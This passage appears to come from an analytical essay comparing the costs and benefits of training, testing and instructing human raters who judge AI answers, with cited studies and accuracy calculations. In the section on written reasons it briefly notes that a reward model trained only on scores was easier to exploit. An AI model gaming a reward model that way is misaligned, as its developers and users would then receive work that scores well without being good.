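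The 20 cents doesn't include the cost of writing the expert's solutions. In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues tried to replace these with ordinary workers' solutions. People who read the expert's solutions were later right 59% of the time, compared with 57% for those who checked two randomly chosen workers' solutions and 59% for those who checked a short solution followed by a long one. The differences were not significant. A group of 34 who happened to check a medium-length solution and then a very long one reached 69%, but the researchers picked out this group after seeing the earlier results, so the figure needs a new test.

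In the first experiment, whether the solution people checked was right made no clear difference to their later accuracy. The solution's length mattered more, with a correlation of 0.46 with later accuracy. If checking detailed work is good training even when the work contains mistakes, raters may already be getting that training on the job.

### Reviewing, feedback and self-assessment

According to Doroudi and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014), found that people improved more by reviewing other workers' output than by doing more of the tasks themselves. The tasks were subjective ones, such as brainstorming, and the study again measured how well people did them.

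Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, asked people to write reviews of six products they owned. One group only wrote the reviews, a second also graded each of their own reviews against a checklist, and a third received an expert's assessment. The same expert scored all the reviews on a nine-point scale without knowing which group each writer was in, though blind ratings from someone else would have been ideal. The average scores were 5.7 for people who only wrote, 6.4 for those who graded themselves and 6.0 for those who got feedback.

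People who only wrote did not improve from one review to the next, while those who graded themselves gained about a quarter of a point each time. Drop-out makes this comparison uncertain too, because 78% of the self-assessment group left before finishing, compared with 47% of those who only wrote. The researchers acknowledge that the weaker writers may have been the ones who left.

Self-assessment helped people write, but the grades they gave themselves were poor measures of quality. They gave their own reviews an average of 7.9, while the expert gave the same reviews an average of 6.1, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.20. A rater who judges an AI's answer against their own attempt may therefore be using a worse standard than they think.

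Feedback worked better in Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues' *Learning from the Crowd* (2016), where people identified the main nutrients in photographed meals. Those who saw an expert's answers and explanations after each training meal improved the most. Those who saw how often other workers had chosen each answer also improved significantly, but less. Telling people whether their peers thought they were right did not help.

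Unlike the web searchers, these people could correct each answer while the feedback was in front of them, which may be why they learned more from it. Their task was also closer to rating, because they made yes-or-no judgments about something on a screen. A developer could copy the cheaper method by showing raters how others had judged each practice item, although this would also spread any mistake that most raters make.

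### Labelled examples that did not help

Studying examples can also be a waste of time. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven graduate students in computer science to read a language model's reasoning about a harmful request and predict whether its final answer would be safe. Those who could first study 100 examples labelled with the right prediction averaged 76% accuracy on 60 new cases, compared with 78% for those who had no examples. The students with examples also agreed with one another less (a kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.50).

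With seven people, a two-point difference means nothing, but a large benefit from the examples would probably have been visible. In the wider data, up to 75% of the model's answers were unsafe, so someone who predicted "unsafe" every time might have scored almost as well as either group.

Most of the students who had the examples found them hard to learn from. Judging by the interviews, they seem to have picked up on misleading features, such as the length of the reasoning. A simple statistical classifier learned more from the same 100 cases, but it used the model's internal activations instead of the text. The text may have contained too little useful information for any amount of study to help, whereas people could learn a reusable method from the web-search solutions.

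The examples were also expensive. One student estimated that studying them fully would take at least 12 hours, and another said 20. At $20 an hour, which one of them considered the minimum for careful work, that would cost $240 to $400 per rater.

### An item attempt or another label

Suppose that a plain label, meaning a yes-or-no verdict without an attempt, takes four minutes and is right 70% of the time. An attempt doubles the time and raises accuracy to 75%. Several raters judge each item, the majority decides, and a coin toss settles ties. If the raters' errors are independent, the final verdicts are right this often:

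| Paid time per item | Labels with an attempt | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 75.0% (one label) | 70.0% (two labels) |
| 24 minutes | 84.4% (three labels) | 83.7% (six labels) |
| 40 minutes | 89.6% (five labels) | 90.1% (ten labels) |

A second plain label doesn't improve accuracy on its own, because a coin toss has to settle any disagreement between the two raters. A small budget is therefore better spent on the attempt. At 24 minutes the two options are almost equal, and with more money the plain labels are slightly better. Three labels with attempts match six plain ones only if the attempt raises each rater's accuracy to at least 74.4%.

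Assuming that an attempt only doubles a rater's time is optimistic for written work. In the experiment by Dow and colleagues, people took an average of 6 minutes and 8 seconds to write a product review, while others took 58 seconds to judge one. At that ratio, one label with an attempt costs as much as about seven labels without one, and three labels with attempts cost as much as 22 without. If raters who skip the attempt are each right 70% of the time, a majority of 22 independent labels would be right 97% of the time. For three labels to match that, the attempt would have to raise each rater's accuracy to about 90%.

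Majority voting is not always the best use of plain labels either. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways of spending a budget on ratings that compare two models. If the developer only wants to know how well each model matches the majority verdict, rating more items generally helps more than adding raters to each one. If the range of opinion matters, they recommend more raters per item, often over ten. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that an analysis that accounts for differences between raters needs a larger budget.

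Attempts look worse when the aim is to compare two models with one label per item. Suppose one model gives good answers ten percentage points more often than the other. If raters are right 70% of the time on good and bad answers alike, their errors shrink the measured difference to four points. If attempting the task raises their accuracy to 75%, the measured difference is five points. Detecting a four-point difference takes about 1.6 times as many labels as detecting a five-point one, but the money saved by skipping attempts buys twice as many. Attempts would have to raise accuracy to about 78% to break even.

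A similar calculation works for ratings on a scale. *PainterBench* (2026) describes a collection of 11,075 drawings in which two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing had a correlation of 0.39. The reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the correlation between two single ratings, is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability is 0.84 with eight ratings per drawing and 0.56 with two. If having raters attempt the task first doubled the cost of a rating, the attempt would have to raise the correlation between single ratings from 0.39 to 0.56 just to match the reliability of paying for a second rating. Reliability measures only how consistent the ratings are, so neither an attempt nor a second rating is certain to make them more accurate.

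### When raters make the same mistakes

More labels help much less when the raters all miss the same errors. In the study by Dow and colleagues, up to five paid workers judged each product review, and their combined ratings correlated with the expert's at only 0.28, compared with 0.39 for a single professional editor's.

Suppose one item in five misleads every rater who judges it without attempting it first. If raters are still right 70% of the time overall, they must be right 87.5% of the time on the other items. Six plain labels now give the right verdict only 78.7% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 80%.

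The value of an attempt then depends on how it affects the errors that raters share. In every row below, an attempt still raises a single rater's accuracy from 70% to 75%.

| Effect of the attempt | Three labels with attempts | Six plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| No errors are shared | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| Raters improve only on items that don't mislead everyone | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Items that mislead everyone fall from 20% to 14% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
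| Items that mislead everyone rise from 20% to 22% | 77.7% | 78.7% |

Attempting the task is most valuable if it makes raters notice a trap they would all have missed. If it leads more of them to the same wrong answer before they see the AI's answer, the developer would do better to buy plain labels. Measuring only individual accuracy in a trial would not distinguish these cases, because accuracy is 75% in all of them.

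Another remedy is to choose raters who make different mistakes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that when a single model judge was used, the reliability of the results levelled off at between 0.60 and 0.79 on four benchmarks, however many items the judge rated. On three of the four, two judges with 30 items each did better than one judge with any number. The limits changed with a different set of judges, so the exact figures won't carry over to people. But raters who share a background or have learned from the same examples may have a similar limit, and practising on identical problems could lower that limit.

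### An hour of practice

If raters stay in the job, practice costs much less than having them attempt every item they rate. At four minutes each, 500 ratings take a little over 33 hours, so an hour of practice adds 3% to the cost. At $50 an hour, the practice adds 10 cents per rating. A four-minute attempt at every item would add $3.33 per rating, or $1,667 over the 500.

So practice can be worth its cost with a far smaller improvement. In the example with six plain labels and independent errors, the developer could instead spend the extra 3% on a seventh and eighth label for about one item in eleven, which would raise the accuracy of the final verdicts by about a third of a percentage point. Practice would do the same if it raised each rater's accuracy from 70% to just under 70.3%.

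A developer is unlikely to detect such a small gain. A trial would need more than half a million ratings in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, compared with about 1,300 for a gain of five points. It would need even more if some raters were consistently better than others. So a developer can find out whether practice helps a lot, but will probably have to guess whether it helps just enough to cover its cost.

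The cost also depends on how long raters stay. The hour of practice adds 30% to the cost of a rater who leaves after 50 ratings. In the study by Doroudi and colleagues, workers answered only five test questions after practicing, which is one reason practice was such poor value there.

Some companies avoid the cost of practice by not paying raters for the time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unpaid training time, low wages and inadequate training among the working conditions of data workers in the United States. Unpaid practice would still hurt the developer if it led good raters to leave or to rush through the practice.

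### Clearer instructions

Better instructions cost little per rating, because the developer writes them once. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts at $250 an hour to judge AI answers to questions about images. After several pilots, they told the experts to focus on major errors and omissions and to ignore ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. All three experts then agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%.

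If the experts' errors were independent, those agreement rates would imply that each expert's accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%. That gain would be larger than the hypothetical one for item attempts and would cost almost nothing. But agreement can also rise because everyone now ignores the same small errors in the work, and Yasunaga and colleagues did not report accuracy.

### Selecting raters with a test

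A test is most useful when applicants differ a lot. Suppose half of them are right 80% of the time and the other half are right 60% of the time. A test of 20 items with known answers and a pass mark of 15 would pass 80% of the stronger half and 13% of the weaker half. Those who passed would be right about 77% of the time on average, compared with 70% for all applicants.

Paying everyone who takes the test would add just under three hours of pay for each rater hired, or about 9% to the cost of 500 ratings. With independent errors, six labels from these raters would give the right verdict 92% of the time, up from 84%. If the two halves were instead right 75% and 65% of the time, the raters who passed would average only 72%, and six labels would reach 86%. In both cases, six labels with the test would be more accurate than three labels with attempts and cost much less than six labels with attempts.

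There is less published evidence for tests on their own. Doroudi and colleagues mention research by Mitra and two others, who found that showing people examples and then giving them a qualification test improved data annotation. Because the two were combined, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from teaching people and how much from removing the weakest. Some recruiters screen people in other ways. Mercor, for example, gives every candidate a 20-minute video interview with an AI, according to Contrary Research. In the same 20 minutes, a candidate could judge five four-minute items with known answers, but five is too few to separate good raters from lucky ones.

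### Reference answers and written reasons

A developer pays for a reference answer once per question, and every rater can use it. If three raters earning $50 an hour each spend four minutes on an attempt, the attempts cost $10. An expert earning $150 an hour could spend the same four minutes writing one reference answer, also for $10. With six raters, the reference would cost half as much as the attempts. The expert's answer is also more likely to be right than a rater's attempt. Solutions from a trusted source greatly improved model judges' verdicts on hard problems, but none of the experiments described here measured the same effect in people who rate language models.

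A reference that gives only the final answer won't reveal some errors. Yasunaga and colleagues collected AI solutions that reached the right answer to college-level and mathematical questions, and their experts found faulty reasoning in about 40% of them. Raters who had attempted the questions would also have missed these errors if they compared only the answers.

A developer with few experts could also ask them to explain their ratings. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small reward model to grade work as an expert would. When the reward model learned from the expert's full written assessments, training with it matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores, but needed only a third as many assessments for short stories and a tenth as many for research plans. A reward model that learned from the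 scores alone was much easier to exploit. The "expert" was a stronger language model, which can write its reasons at little cost. If explaining a rating took a human expert three times as long as giving a score alone, there would be no saving on stories.

### The options at one price

The next table compares the options, all at $50 an hour, four minutes per rating and 500 ratings per rater. It includes an assumed ten minutes for each rater to read instructions or worked solutions, but not the cost of writing them.

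| Option | Extra cost per rating | Nearest measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | 2 cents | Unanimous agreement rose from 61% to 75% |
| Reading worked solutions | 2 cents | Accuracy at doing a task rose from 48% to 61% |
| An hour of practice | 10 cents | Accuracy at doing a task rose from 48% to 54%, not significantly |
| A paid 20-item test | 29 cents | Better annotation, in combination with examples |
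| A reference answer shared by six raters | $1.67 | Large gains for model judges |
| An attempt at every item | $3.33 | Little change in how well people told an AI's right answers from its wrong ones |
| One more rater per item | $3.33 | Reliability of creativity ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.56 |

Only the effects of clearer instructions, reference answers and item attempts were measured with judges rating an AI's answers. The effect of clearer instructions is on agreement rather than accuracy, and the judges who used reference answers were models. The prices are much more certain than the benefits. The first four options together cost less than 50 cents per rating, so on price it makes sense to try them before paying for attempts.

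A developer could also reserve attempts for disputed items. Two raters would give plain labels, and if they disagreed, a third would attempt the item and then judge it. With the accuracies used above and independent errors, the final verdict would be right 80.5% of the time and take an average of 11.4 paid minutes. Three plain labels on every item take 12 minutes and are right 78.4% of the time. Using a plain third label only on disputed items would give the same 78.4% in 9.7 minutes, because the third rater is skipped when the first two agree. Having the third rater attempt the item therefore adds 2.1 percentage points of accuracy and 1.7 minutes, if attempts help as much on disputed items as on others. Disputed items are probably harder, so more of the attempts would fail.
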